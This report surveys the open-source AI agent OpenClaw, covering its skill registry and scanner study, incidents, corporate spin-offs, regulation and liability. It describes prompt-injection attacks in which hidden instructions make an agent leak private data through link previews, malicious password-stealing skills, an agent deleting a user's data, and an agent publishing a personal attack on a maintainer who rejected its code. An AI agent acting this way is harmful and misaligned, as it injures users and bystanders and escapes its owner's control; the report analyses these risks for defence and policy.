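El Maghraoui, a researcher at IBM, contrasts OpenClaw with agents from large companies, which typically control the model, memory, tools and security. She calls OpenClaw a "loose, open-source layer" that can be very powerful if it has full access to a system. Based on the evidence from 2026, she was right that a community could build a useful agent without a large company behind it, although nearly everyone in that community relied on companies' models.

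### Moltbook

Around the time the project was renamed Moltbot, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a social network where AI agents write the posts and people are only supposed to read them. According to Kris Yotam's wiki, Moltbook contributed to OpenClaw's sudden popularity. In one post, shown in *Agents Unleashed*, an agent asked whether "my human" could legally fire it for refusing unethical requests.

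Such posts are weak evidence of what agents would do on their own, because the owner writes an agent's instructions and can tell it what to post. Moltbook was also much smaller than it looked. In early February the security company Wiz found that outsiders could read its database, which listed about 1.5 million agents but only some 17,000 owners, or about 88 agents per owner.

### The boom in skills

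The most thorough study of OpenClaw's growth is *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), published in September 2026 by two researchers at Monash University in Australia. It combines the project's code history with copies of ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry of skills, from March, June and July. Much of the March copy had been lost, so Xiong and Zhang rebuilt it from an archive and from the creation dates in the June copy.

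Developers made 2,151 commits (saved changes to the code) in December 2025, 16,832 in May 2026 and 7,124 in June. Bug reports and proposed changes peaked earlier, in March. ClawHub grew from 33,399 listings on 20 March to 65,175 on 22 June. More than three fifths of the listings visible in June dated from March and April.

At the average rate between those two dates, the registry was doubling about every three months. It had 68,096 listings on 14 July, and at the slower rate of the three weeks before that, it would take almost a year to double. This slowdown fits an S-shaped curve, though a new burst of interest could still speed up growth again.

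In June, 77.86% of these skills had neither a star nor a comment, so hardly anyone was visibly checking them. Yet 85.06% of the skills whose text Xiong and Zhang could read showed signs of needing sensitive powers, such as running commands, reading passwords or using the network. That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because they searched the text for patterns, and a web address was enough to count as network use. Only 1.61% showed signs of destructive actions. The skills without stars or comments also showed slightly fewer such signs, on average, than those with comments.

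Human review of ClawHub's new listings would have been a big job, but feasible. ClawHub gained 31,776 listings in 13 weeks. At ten minutes each, reading them would have taken about 5,300 hours, or full-time work for roughly ten people over that period. This estimate excludes updates to existing skills, and ten minutes may be too short to spot a carefully hidden trick. The cost would still be modest for a company the size of OpenAI or Nvidia, but not for a group of volunteers.

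ClawHub used three automatic scanners instead: an AI model that reads the skill, a tool that looks for suspicious patterns in its files, and VirusTotal, which combines the results of many antivirus programs. All three gave a clear result for 61,990 skills, but their results differed for 23,702 (38%). Only 446 skills got a warning from all three. Most warnings were for "suspicious" rather than "malicious" skills, and the AI scanner labelled only one skill malicious.

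To find out which scanner was right, two people with software security experience judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then settled their disagreements. They flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that someone should review, even without proof of bad intent.

| Scanner | Share of skills the reviewers flagged that it caught | Share of its warnings the reviewers agreed with | Share of skills the reviewers cleared that it passed |
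|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 61% | 67% | 81% |
| Pattern search | 22% | 75% | 95% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 51% | 85% |

Even the best scanner missed about four in ten of the skills that worried the reviewers, and the reviewers would have flagged roughly a quarter of the skills that all three scanners passed. However, these figures come from a pool of only 276 skills, because Xiong and Zhang needed skills whose files had not changed since their March archive. The pool therefore includes nothing from the later part of the boom, and the scanners could be better or worse at judging newer skills.

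A skill's popularity was no substitute for scanning it. Xiong and Zhang tested seven simple facts about a skill, including its downloads, stars and number of versions, and found that none consistently predicted whether it would still be listed in July. Across all the June data, skills with more downloads were more likely to remain listed, but among skills created before late March, they were less likely to. Nearly 98% of all the June listings were still there three weeks later, so there were few disappearances to test against.

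Outsiders may find it harder to repeat this work because, while the study was under way, ClawHub's public archive of skill files went offline and the site stopped showing the text of comments. OpenClaw had good public data early on, but no law required anyone to keep it available.

### Stars, downloads and people

None of the commonly quoted figures for OpenClaw's growth is a count of its users.

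| Figure | What it counts | Why it is not a number of users |
|---|---|---|
| 196,000 GitHub stars, February 2026 | Accounts that bookmarked the project | A star takes one click and stays after someone loses interest |
| 65,175 skill listings, June 2026 | Skills on public offer | One person can publish hundreds, and nobody has to install them |
| 62.3 million skill downloads, June 2026 | Copies fetched from ClawHub | One user may fetch many, and so may an automatic program |
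| 16,832 commits, May 2026 | Changes to the code | AI agents can produce them in large numbers |

The star count comes from Willison. Stars are especially misleading in comparisons with Linux. It is 17 years older than GitHub, and its developers don't accept changes through the site. Most people who run Linux have had no reason to star it there.

Downloads seem closer to real use, but the typical ClawHub skill had 515 downloads and no stars or comments. Many of those downloads probably came from programs that copy or scan the whole registry, which add to the count of every skill, including those nobody uses. Hundreds of people may instead have tried each skill without leaving a star or comment, but that seems less likely.

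The largest figure is the hardest to interpret. When OpenClaw announced its foundation in July, it claimed that "4.5 million new claws" were being created every week. If each were a new person, OpenClaw would have gained 45 million users in ten weeks. This conflicts with the project's own statement in late September, in *OpenClaw Enterprise* (Lin, 2026), that actual deployment of such agents "remains limited" and that most organizations' IT departments ban them by default. The weekly figure probably includes repeated and automatic installations.

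OpenClaw spread quickly among programmers and enthusiasts, but far more people heard of it than ran it. Without a count of users, nobody can say whether it has come into wide use, or when. Researchers can measure OpenClaw's governance lag from its release, its sudden fame or a known harm, but not yet from wide use.

### Harms so far

*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) calls agents of this kind "insecure by default". The agents read text from strangers, act without waiting for permission, accept add-ons from anyone and often have access to private files and passwords. Each of these is manageable alone, but together they mean that a misleading sentence in an email could lead to a real action on the user's computer, whereas a chatbot that misread it would only give a bad answer.

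Some harm has come from mistakes rather than attacks. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) mentions Summer Yue, a Meta employee whose OpenClaw agent deleted data she had not meant to lose. Other harm was deliberate. In early February 2026, Koi Security checked 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found that 341 were malicious, most of them part of one campaign to steal passwords and other private data. Many users had also left their agents' control pages open to the internet.

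Agents can affect people who never installed one. In February, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a popular charting library, rejected code that an OpenClaw agent had submitted. The agent then published a blog post attacking him personally. The post did not identify the agent's owner, so he had difficulty knowing whom to complain to.

These incidents show what can go wrong, but not how often. American aviation in 1922 had at least rough counts of accidents and aircraft, but OpenClaw has neither a reliable count of incidents nor a count of users to divide it by. Li and colleagues offer a framework for thinking about the risks but say they have not tested it. The known cases are probably only some of the total, because victims may not notice a stolen password for months or connect it with a skill they installed.

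### From an open project to company products

Companies began to market the idea almost immediately. In February the founder of AI.com, who had paid $70 million for the web address, ran a Super Bowl ad for what he described as an easy and secure version of OpenClaw. Visitors to the site could only reserve a name, and Willison thought it looked like vaporware.

Nvidia's NemoClaw, announced in March, was more substantial. It adds security and privacy controls to OpenClaw itself, so Nvidia gains if OpenClaw succeeds and more people need Nvidia's chips. Chaudhary (2026), in *Why Nvidia's NemoClaw signals the true enterprise agent era*, took it as a sign that businesses were ready for agents. Lin's account of IT departments, written nearly three months later, suggests this conclusion was premature.

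Meta took the design to a much larger audience when it launched a personal agent called Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. Muse runs on Meta's computers, and people can use it through an app, a website or WhatsApp, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026). Within two weeks, a user asked Muse to compare its files with OpenClaw's. Muse reported that both had the same set of file names and nearly the same core sentences in SOUL.md.

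Nat Friedman, who leads product work at Meta's AI laboratory, replied that his team had built Muse from scratch but that OpenClaw had strongly inspired it. He had bought several hundred small Mac computers for his staff after trying OpenClaw in January. He said Steinberger had got the file layout exactly right. Meta has not published Muse's code, so outsiders can't check how much of it is original, but they can see that the design spread as readable text, which is easy to copy.

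Meta also changed how the agent gets permission to act. In Muse, the model can suggest an action, but a separate system called Sentinel allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user. Meta's executives told Axios that people who must approve every small step may start approving without looking, so Muse requests approval mainly for sensitive ones. That seems sensible, though it leaves Meta to decide what counts as sensitive.

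People installed Muse about 2.8 million times in its first 12 days, 华尔街见闻 reports. On 21 October Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA. That is about 3% of the two countries' adults, though some will have tried Muse once and stopped. The account count is still a better measure of adoption than anything available for OpenClaw, and Meta could provide it because every copy of Muse runs on Meta's servers.

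OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in the same month as Muse. They can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts that the user connects. At first only customers on more expensive plans could use them, but Fortune reported that OpenAI opened them to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December. Steinberger had written in February that his next mission was to build an agent "that even my mum can use". AI companies had been developing agents before he released OpenClaw, so this doesn't show that Dots derives from it.

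The early comparison with Napster has therefore held up quite well, though large companies followed much faster this time. Apple opened its music store almost four years after Napster appeared, while Meta's Muse came less than ten months after the first version of OpenClaw. Muse is also easier for governments to regulate than OpenClaw, because Meta can change or switch off every copy at once.

### OpenClaw in autumn 2026

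Public interest in OpenClaw had fallen well below its March peak by the end of August, judging by the Google searches cited in Franzen (2026), *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*. Even so, version 2.0, released on 30 August, contained work by 933 people and more than 16,000 accepted changes, which Rudolph says was about half of all the changes the project had ever accepted. The drop in commits that Xiong and Zhang recorded in June was therefore not the start of a lasting decline in development.

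But more changes do not necessarily mean that more people worked on OpenClaw. Steinberger told users that the team had spent those two months building "OpenClaw with OpenClaw", so agents did much of the work. OpenClaw therefore resembles Auto-GPT less than the two projects' early fame would suggest. Auto-GPT's users gave up on it largely because it could not finish long tasks, while OpenClaw's developers rely on it every day.

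The project now also targets businesses. Version 2.0 lets several people share an agent and lets an administrator limit what each of them can do. OpenAI started a separate product, OpenClaw Enterprise, and gave it to the foundation. Red Hat and OpenAI were testing it internally in September, and Lin recommended it only for pilot projects until its full release, planned for later that year. Further updates to the main program followed, including OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026).

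If OpenClaw's developers lost interest, others could carry on. Li and colleagues list 30 similar projects, some small enough to run on an old phone or a cheap microchip. One of them, NanoClaw, attracted users who wanted stronger separation between the agent and the rest of the computer. Franzen thinks OpenClaw can now offer similar protection, "but not necessarily by default". Users may therefore have to switch it on themselves, and a hobbyist may never open the settings. The foundation also can't make anyone install a safer version. Berkeley's programmers faced the same problem in 1988, when they could send out a fix but had to rely on each site to apply it.

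## Official responses to open-source agents, and the lessons proposed for their developers

China's central government was warning people about OpenClaw while some local governments were offering money to those who built on it. The first warning came within weeks of the project's sudden fame. StratNews Global's *China Flags OpenClaw's Security Risks* reports that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology said it had found people running the agent with inadequate security settings. On 11 March 2026, a vulnerability database under the ministry published "six dos and six don'ts". The advice included installing official updates, strictly limiting the agent's exposure to the internet and giving it only the access its task requires, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026).

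The guidance for state employees was firmer. Reuters reported on the same day that government agencies and state-owned companies had warned staff against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Tom's Hardware called this a ban in its headline, *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*, but its text also describes a warning. Either way, this was an employer's instruction about work computers, and a programmer in Shanghai could still run OpenClaw at home.

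Meanwhile, Shenzhen's Longgang district offered grants of up to 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) to companies with a single founder, and Wuxi offered up to 5 million yuan for OpenClaw-based advances in robotics and industry, according to Fortune (2026). These policies can be consistent, since a government can want companies to experiment with a tool it doesn't trust with its own files. On 8 May China's internet regulator issued "Implementation Opinions" on agents. AI Agent Store's *Weekly signal* (2026) treated them as a reason for companies there to prepare for registration. Chinese documents of this kind usually set policy for officials, and binding measures may come later.

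### Advice and standards elsewhere

Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, explained in more detail how link previews can leak private data. Chat apps such as Telegram and Discord automatically open links to show a preview. If an attacker's hidden instruction makes an agent write a link containing private data, the app may send that data to the attacker even if nobody clicks the link. ThaiCERT's *Warning for OpenClaw Users* passes on experts' advice to run the agent in an isolated part of the computer and to download add-ons only from trusted sources.

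Some governments had begun work on agents before OpenClaw became famous. On 22 January, days before it did, Singapore published a framework for organizations that use agents, and MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the first of its kind. Compliance is voluntary, but organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains.

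The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February, according to Werner (2026) in *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative to Promote Secure, Interoperable Autonomous Systems*. The initiative aims for agents to act securely for their users and work with one another's software. Work on the standards was only starting, so developers had nothing new to comply with yet. Spain's data protection authority published 71 pages of guidance on agents on 18 February, according to adamleonsmith in *AI Agents Under EU Law*.

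### How the EU's AI Act applies

The European Union already had a binding law, the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, almost 16 months before Steinberger saved the first code for OpenClaw, although most of its rules were to apply later. The Act has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission says the Act's definitions are broad enough to cover them. The Commission had added this to its official answers by 12 May 2026, when the law firm ECIJA wrote about it in *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026).

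The Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they count as high-risk, involve a prohibited practice or come under the transparency rules. The last exception matters most for an agent like OpenClaw. Since 2 August 2026, when the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act, AI systems that interact with people have had to tell them that they are dealing with AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission had adopted its final guidelines on the transparency rules on 20 July (Mayer Brown, 2026). The guidelines discuss both open-source providers and agents, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

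It is less clear who has to comply when the program is free. The Act mostly covers software supplied in the course of a commercial activity. This can include software that is given away, and lawyers could argue over whether a foundation with corporate sponsors is supplying it commercially. The Act's duties for users do not apply to anyone who runs an agent for purely private purposes. Moving abroad does not exempt developers, because the Act can apply wherever an agent's output reaches the EU, as the industry foundation AAIF tells them. Fudan University's *The Global Expansion of Open-Source AI Agents and the EU's Industrial Dilemma* (2026) notes that Steinberger had moved to San Francisco.

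Even full compliance would have done little to help Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer whom an OpenClaw agent attacked in a blog post. He would have received a notice that he was dealing with an AI, but no information about whose it was.

A business that used OpenClaw to screen job applicants would face much stricter rules, because the Act treats AI used in employment as high-risk. Those rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the new date as 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to the late preparation of technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

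The same amendment banned AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent, and its explanation of the ban takes account of how a developer released the system. A company that keeps control of its system through a website can monitor and respond to misuse. Other providers must take whatever corrective measures are reasonable given their "release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)". European legislators have thus accepted, at least for this ban, that a developer may be unable to fix every copy.

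*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists several other European laws that agent providers must follow, including the Cyber Resilience Act and a revised directive on product liability. The Act has required software makers to report certain vulnerabilities since September 2026, and the directive makes them strictly liable for defective products from 9 December. Both exempt open-source software developed outside commercial activity, though a foundation that supports software for business use can have some lighter security duties. A company that builds OpenClaw into a product it sells is not exempt. The heaviest obligations therefore fall on whoever makes money from the agent, even though they may have written very little of it.

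### Who "accesses" a computer when an agent does it

The most important American ruling on agents so far concerns a company's product, but its reasoning may protect open-source developers more than it protects the company that won. The case was brought under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law prosecutors used to convict Robert Morris for his worm. The act covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and victims can sue if they lose at least $5,000 in a year.

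Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the agent off its site and sued on 4 November 2025, according to the legal technology company HaystackID. On 9 March 2026 a district judge barred Perplexity's agents from the site. Appeal judges suspended her order while they considered the case. On 4 August a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the order.

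Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, based the decision on how the Assistant works. It takes screenshots of the browser on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the customer's browser exchanges data with Amazon. The Supreme Court held in 2021 that accessing a computer means entering it or part of it, and Perplexity's machines never entered Amazon's. The Assistant could not break the law either, because the statute applies to "whoever" gains access, and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The customer was therefore the one who accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

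Amazon relied on a 2016 case in which the same court had held Power Ventures liable. Power had caused messages to go out on Facebook with its users' permission, and continued after Facebook told it to stop. Smith answered that the court had assumed Power accessed Facebook's computers and had mainly discussed whether that access was authorized. He also applied the principle that courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity were guilty of hacking, its customers might be guilty of helping it, and he doubted that Congress had meant to criminalize people for using an agent to shop.

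The panel judged only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far. It did not decide whether a developer with more control over its agent would be accessing the website, or whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, such as negligence law. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the panel also did not decide whether Perplexity had authorization or whether Amazon's costs counted as a loss under the statute. Amazon may still use its terms of service against customers. The court rejected a further request from Amazon on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the lawsuit continues in the district court.

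OpenClaw also runs on the user's computer, but it gets its instructions from whichever model the user has chosen, whereas Perplexity sends instructions to its own agent. On Smith's reasoning, OpenClaw's developers should be at less legal risk than Perplexity was. That is good news for programmers like those advised by EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case. Such programmers often worry about the hacking law merely because they have made a tool that other people use to visit websites.

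The law firm Cooley warns in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) that agents carry more legal risk when they don't pass through the user's computer. Meta's Muse, which runs on Meta's machines, may therefore have less protection than OpenClaw. The ruling gives developers a legal reason to put agents where nobody can switch them off, much as Napster's defeat in court rewarded programmers who did without a central server.

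Wu (2026) argues in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that where the software runs is a poor test, because agents increasingly run on their providers' servers. Wu would instead ask whom the agent was acting for. A company would have its customer's permission to enter a site unless it used the visit for a project of its own. This test would treat Muse and OpenClaw alike. A website usually cannot see what the user told the agent to do, but Wu answers that the site can examine the requests that reach its servers and obtain the rest of the evidence in a lawsuit.

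Users may now be easier legal targets than developers. The law professor Eric Goldman raises this possibility in comments attached to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), and HaystackID cites the journalist Mike Masnick, who predicts that websites could sue users as the record industry once did. Those lawsuits did not end file sharing, so Amazon may not want to try the same approach.

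The panel also had no reason to consider an agent that follows a stranger's hidden instruction to access someone else's account. The statute requires intent, but the user would not have intended that access, and the stranger may be impossible to find.

### The White House Accord and the record so far

No volunteers are among the named participants in the American government's main agreement with AI companies. President Trump signed the agreement, a set of voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. On 3 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

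That list includes several companies the OpenClaw Foundation depends on, but not the foundation itself. If an auditor persuaded OpenAI or Anthropic to make its models better at resisting hidden instructions, OpenClaw users who call those models would benefit without installing anything. Nvidia and OpenAI also have their own versions of OpenClaw. None of this helps someone who runs another developer's model on their own computer. Congress had AI bills under consideration but had passed no law on agents by early December.

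The table counts days from 24 November 2025, the date of OpenClaw's first code, and from 26 January 2026, when the project was going viral.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Kind | Days from first code | Days from fame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 January | Singapore's framework | Advice | 59 | −4 |
| 17 February | NIST's initiative | Start of standards work | 85 | 22 |
| 18 February | Spanish guidance | Advice | 86 | 23 |
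| 9 March | Order against Perplexity | Binding on one company, since lifted | 105 | 42 |
| 11 March | Chinese security guidelines | Advice | 107 | 44 |
| 11 March (reported) | Limits in Chinese state workplaces | Employers' instruction | 107 | 44 |
| 8 May | Chinese opinions on agents | Policy | 165 | 102 |
| 2 August | EU transparency rules apply | Binding rule | 251 | 188 |
| 4 August | Ninth Circuit ruling | Binding precedent | 253 | 190 |
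| 29 September | White House Accord | Voluntary commitment | 309 | 246 |

Governments gave advice quickly. China's guidelines came about five weeks after Koi Security found malicious skills on ClawHub. American regulators took about as long to approve trading halts after the flash crash of 2010, but those halts were compulsory. The binding measures recorded here for agents all rest on laws written before OpenClaw existed, as happened with PGP and Napster. Not counting employers' instructions, no binding rule aimed specifically at open-source agents had appeared by 5 December 2026, 376 days after OpenClaw's first code and 313 days after it became famous.

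### Write the standards before the law does

NIST wants industry to take the lead on technical standards for agents. Through its *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, it also hopes to see open protocols, which anyone can use. The best precedent is the electrical code, which fire insurers backed before cities made it law.

Corporate IT departments could play the role for agents that insurers played for earlier technologies, since most of them ban software like OpenClaw by default. A standard could specify how a skill declares the powers it needs, how the agent asks for permission and what it records about each action. An IT department could then allow only agents that pass a published test. The OpenClaw Foundation could add that test to the project's code, so that every proposed change must pass it before a maintainer accepts it.

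But a hobbyist needs nobody's approval, just as most barnstormers had no use for the pilots' register at Underwriters' Laboratories. Standards can also arrive too late. The EU wrote its law first and relied on standards bodies to fill in the details. When they fell behind, it postponed its rules for high-risk systems. Standards also risk putting volunteers at a disadvantage, because large companies can send staff to standards meetings and small projects usually can't. A free test that anyone can run would reduce that problem, but somebody would have to pay for its upkeep.

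### Secure the registry

Xiong and Zhang's study of ClawHub supports putting more effort into checking skills, since automatic scanners miss many of the ones that worry human reviewers. Official advice has mostly left this checking to users. Telling them to download only from trusted sources doesn't help much when a skill's popularity indicates so little about its safety.

ClawHub is a central point of control, as Napster's servers were, but it could use that control more gently. It could hold back any new skill that needs sensitive permissions until a person has read it, then digitally sign the approved version so that nobody could change it undetected. Agents could also check a list of withdrawn skills each day and stop using any listed. Reading every new listing was too much work for volunteers during the boom, but it may be manageable for a foundation with corporate sponsors.

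However, anyone can publish a skill on an ordinary web page and invite people to paste it into their agents. If ClawHub became slow or strict, some users would go elsewhere, as Napster's users did. But Napster's users wanted the songs that the court wanted to block, whereas hardly anyone wants a skill that steals their passwords, so most people would probably stay with a registry that protected them. The list of withdrawn skills would worry me more if it could disable a whole agent, but even without that power, whoever controlled it could remove useful skills from thousands of computers at once.

 

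### Make the safe setting the default

Li and colleagues complain that open-source agents are insecure by default. It is best to address this early, because a bad default is hard to undo. Weak export encryption remained on many websites for 15 years after the rules changed, because people rarely change settings that seem to work and no one could recall the old copies of the software.

The Spanish guidance includes a test for an agent's settings, which adamleonsmith calls the "rule of 2". As security engineers commonly state it, an agent should have no more than two of these abilities at once: reading text from strangers, seeing private data, and acting on the outside world without approval. An agent with all three can read an email from an attacker, find a password and send it off, but this attack fails if any one of the abilities is missing.

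But useful tasks often need all three. The parent who wants a message when the school emails about homework needs an agent that reads strangers' emails, sees a private inbox and sends messages. A developer could keep that task fairly safe by letting the agent message only the parent and turning off link previews. But a general-purpose agent has thousands of possible tasks, and someone has to work out suitable limits for each. If the agent keeps asking for permission instead, people may approve requests without reading them, as Meta's executives warned. Some people will switch to a copy of the program with the limits removed. Safe defaults still protect everyone who never opens the settings, and that group probably grows as an agent spreads beyond programmers.

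### Report incidents openly

Liu's case for better reporting on robots also applies to agents. Without such reporting, victims can go uncounted, as they did with the Morris worm. Users may each think they made a mistake when a shared record would show that they had all installed the same skill.

The OpenClaw Foundation could publish each confirmed incident with the version, skills and settings involved. It would also need a rough count of active agents to work out how common incidents are, and users could agree to be counted anonymously. Twenty stolen passwords would be a rate of 0.2% among 10,000 agents but 0.002% among a million, and the two rates would call for quite different responses.

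Publishing a flaw also tells attackers where to look, as Berkeley's fix did in 1988, so security researchers usually tell the developer privately and publish the details once a fix is ready. This protects an open-source project less than a company, because anyone can read the fix in the public code and work out what was wrong. A project therefore gains little by keeping quiet after releasing a fix, but volunteers may still hesitate to publish a list of flaws that a victim's lawyer could use against them.

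### Settle who is liable

Workmen's compensation, which replaced lawsuits over fault with almost automatic payment, is the strongest historical argument for deciding early who pays for harm. Singapore's framework applies a similar idea by keeping organizations accountable for their agents. Wu would divide responsibility between user and provider according to whose purpose the agent was serving.

Dividing responsibility works only if the victim can find someone to hold responsible. Agents could carry an identifier that leads to their owner, much as Connecticut required owners to register their "air ships" in 1911. A website that hosted an agent's blog post could then pass a complaint on to the owner.

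But websites can block agents that identify themselves, and this was at the centre of Amazon's dispute with Perplexity. Browsers send websites a line of text describing themselves. Perplexity chose not to identify its agent in that line, which Amazon could have used to block it. Developers have little reason to label their agents if websites then block them, and anyone can delete the label from open-source code.

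The more serious objection is that a factory owner could buy insurance and add its cost to the price of the goods, but a volunteer who gives a program away has no price to raise. Heavy liability might therefore persuade people to stop publishing. The European exemption for non-commercial software avoids this, but it leaves some victims with nobody to sue except a user who may have no money.

### Avoid laws that fix today's design

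Dickinson would leave most disputes about new technology to the courts, partly because early statutes tend to describe the machines of their day. Britain's Locomotive Act, for example, set rules for steam engines. An essay carried by ThreatCluster argues that the AI Act has a related problem with agents. The Act's accuracy rules are hard to apply to an agent with open-ended tasks, because there may be no clear standard for judging its performance. The essay also raises the question of how a person is supposed to oversee software that acts on its own.

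Legislators could write rules about results instead. A law might forbid an agent to spend its owner's money without authority, and let developers decide whether to use a confirmation message, a spending limit or a method not yet invented. Developers can prepare for changes in the law by keeping the part of the program that grants permission separate, as Meta did with Sentinel, so that they can replace that part without rebuilding the agent.

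The AI Act is also evidence against waiting to regulate. It defines AI broadly enough that the Commission could apply it to agents without a new law, and legislators amended it within two years, whereas British motorists waited until 1896 for a change in the law. Courts can also struggle with old wording, as the Ninth Circuit did when it had to decide what "access" meant in a hacking law from the 1980s. Delay also leaves people unprotected. Because the standards weren't ready, a European whom an agent wrongly rejects for a job before December 2027 will not have the Act's high-risk safeguards.

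## How comparisons with past technologies mislead

Most proposed lessons for open-source agents rest on comparisons with older cases, such as fire insurers, workmen's compensation or Napster's servers. These comparisons can mislead if they use convenient dates or leave out awkward cases. They can also mislead when every date is right, if the two technologies differ in a way that affected the outcome.

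### Convenient dates and forgotten failures

The regulatory lag for American aviation alone can be anywhere from 3 to 63 years, depending on which events mark the start and end, so people with strong views about regulators can usually find an accurate number to support them. If a researcher can start each count at the first demonstration, wide use or the first known harm, and end it at the first rule or a working regime, each technology has six possible lags. A researcher who chooses separately for each of seven technologies can produce 6^7, or 279,936, different tables, all with correct dates.

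How long OpenClaw has gone unregulated also depends on which rules are counted. A critic of governments who counts only binding rules aimed at open-source agents can correctly say that 376 days have passed without one. A defender who counts any rule that covers these agents can correctly reply that the EU's AI Act entered into force before OpenClaw existed. Medical researchers guard against choosing a measure to suit a conclusion by registering what they will measure before they see the results, but people who compare technologies rarely do this.

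Comparisons with past technologies also tend to focus on the ones that succeeded. Commentators compared OpenClaw with Linux, the iPhone, ChatGPT and Napster, but seldom with Auto-GPT, a much more similar project that faded within months. Suppose that 20 software projects become famous overnight and only four last. A historian who studies only those four will find that all of them began with sudden fame, and may take it as a sign of lasting success, even though 16 of the 20 failed.

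Leaving out failed technologies matters less when the question is how long governments took to regulate the technologies that became important. But nobody knows in a technology's first year whether it will become important, so a forecast made then has to account for those that failed.

### Technologies still waiting for a rule

Unregulated technologies are easy to leave out because their lag has no end date. In another invented example, governments regulated three technologies 8, 16 and 23 years after their first demonstrations. Two others remain unregulated, one after 10 years and one after 30. Dropping these two gives a median lag of 16 years, but it leaves out the fact that one technology has already gone 30 years without regulation, longer than any of the other three.

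The Kaplan-Meier method, published in 1958, includes technologies that have not yet been regulated. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. For each year in which a rule arrived, the method calculates the share of still-unregulated technologies that got through the year without one. Multiplying these shares together gives an estimate of the share of technologies that remain unregulated.

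| Year | Waiting just before | Regulated that year | Share that got past it | Estimated share still unregulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 80% |
| 16 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 53% |
| 23 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 27% |

Between years 8 and 16, the number of technologies still waiting for a rule falls from five to three. One got its rule in year 8. Researchers have been able to observe the other for only 10 years, so it counts as unregulated up to year 10 and then leaves the calculation. By year 16 the estimated share still unregulated is 4/5 × 2/3, or 53%, and after year 23 it is half of that. The median is the first year in which this share drops to half or less, so it is 23 years instead of 16.

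Five cases are too few for a precise answer. The true median is the third-shortest of the five lags, so it must be from 16 to 23 years. It will be 16 if the younger unregulated technology gets its rule before year 16, and 23 if that rule comes after year 23. The method also assumes that technologies that leave the count early have the same prospects of regulation as those that stay. If governments now regulate faster, the estimate will be too high for recent technologies.

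Failure-First would have done better to use this method than to take a median from the nine of its 90 events that had reached enforcement. But a very new case adds little information, even with a good method. Adding OpenClaw to the invented example as a sixth technology, unregulated after one year, would change none of the numbers in the table, because OpenClaw would leave the count before the first rule arrived in year 8.

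### RAND's comparison with four technologies

Mistakes about how alike two technologies are are harder to correct, because no formula shows which differences matter. The most systematic comparison of AI with earlier technologies is Vermeer's 2024 RAND report, which covers nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these four mainly because influential people were already proposing their rules as models for AI, so they are not a random sample. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, while a statement published by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, called for openness and broad access.

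Vermeer's criteria include the resources needed to compete, the physical assets a government could control, whether people agree about the risk, and whether the main uses are public or private. His summary table also covers security and military use.

| | Serious security or safety risk | Military and civilian uses | Costly to compete | Controllable physical assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
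| Internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Vermeer's conclusions depend on how dangerous AI is and how it is developed. If AI is dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor, an agency like the IAEA might work, provided that governments agree about the danger. If AI poses little risk, governments could do what the United States did with the internet, paying for early research and then leaving standards mostly to private organizations. If AI is dangerous but cheap to develop, Vermeer warns against repeating the export controls on encryption. He prefers the approach to genetic engineering, in which trusted scientific bodies helped researchers agree on limits.

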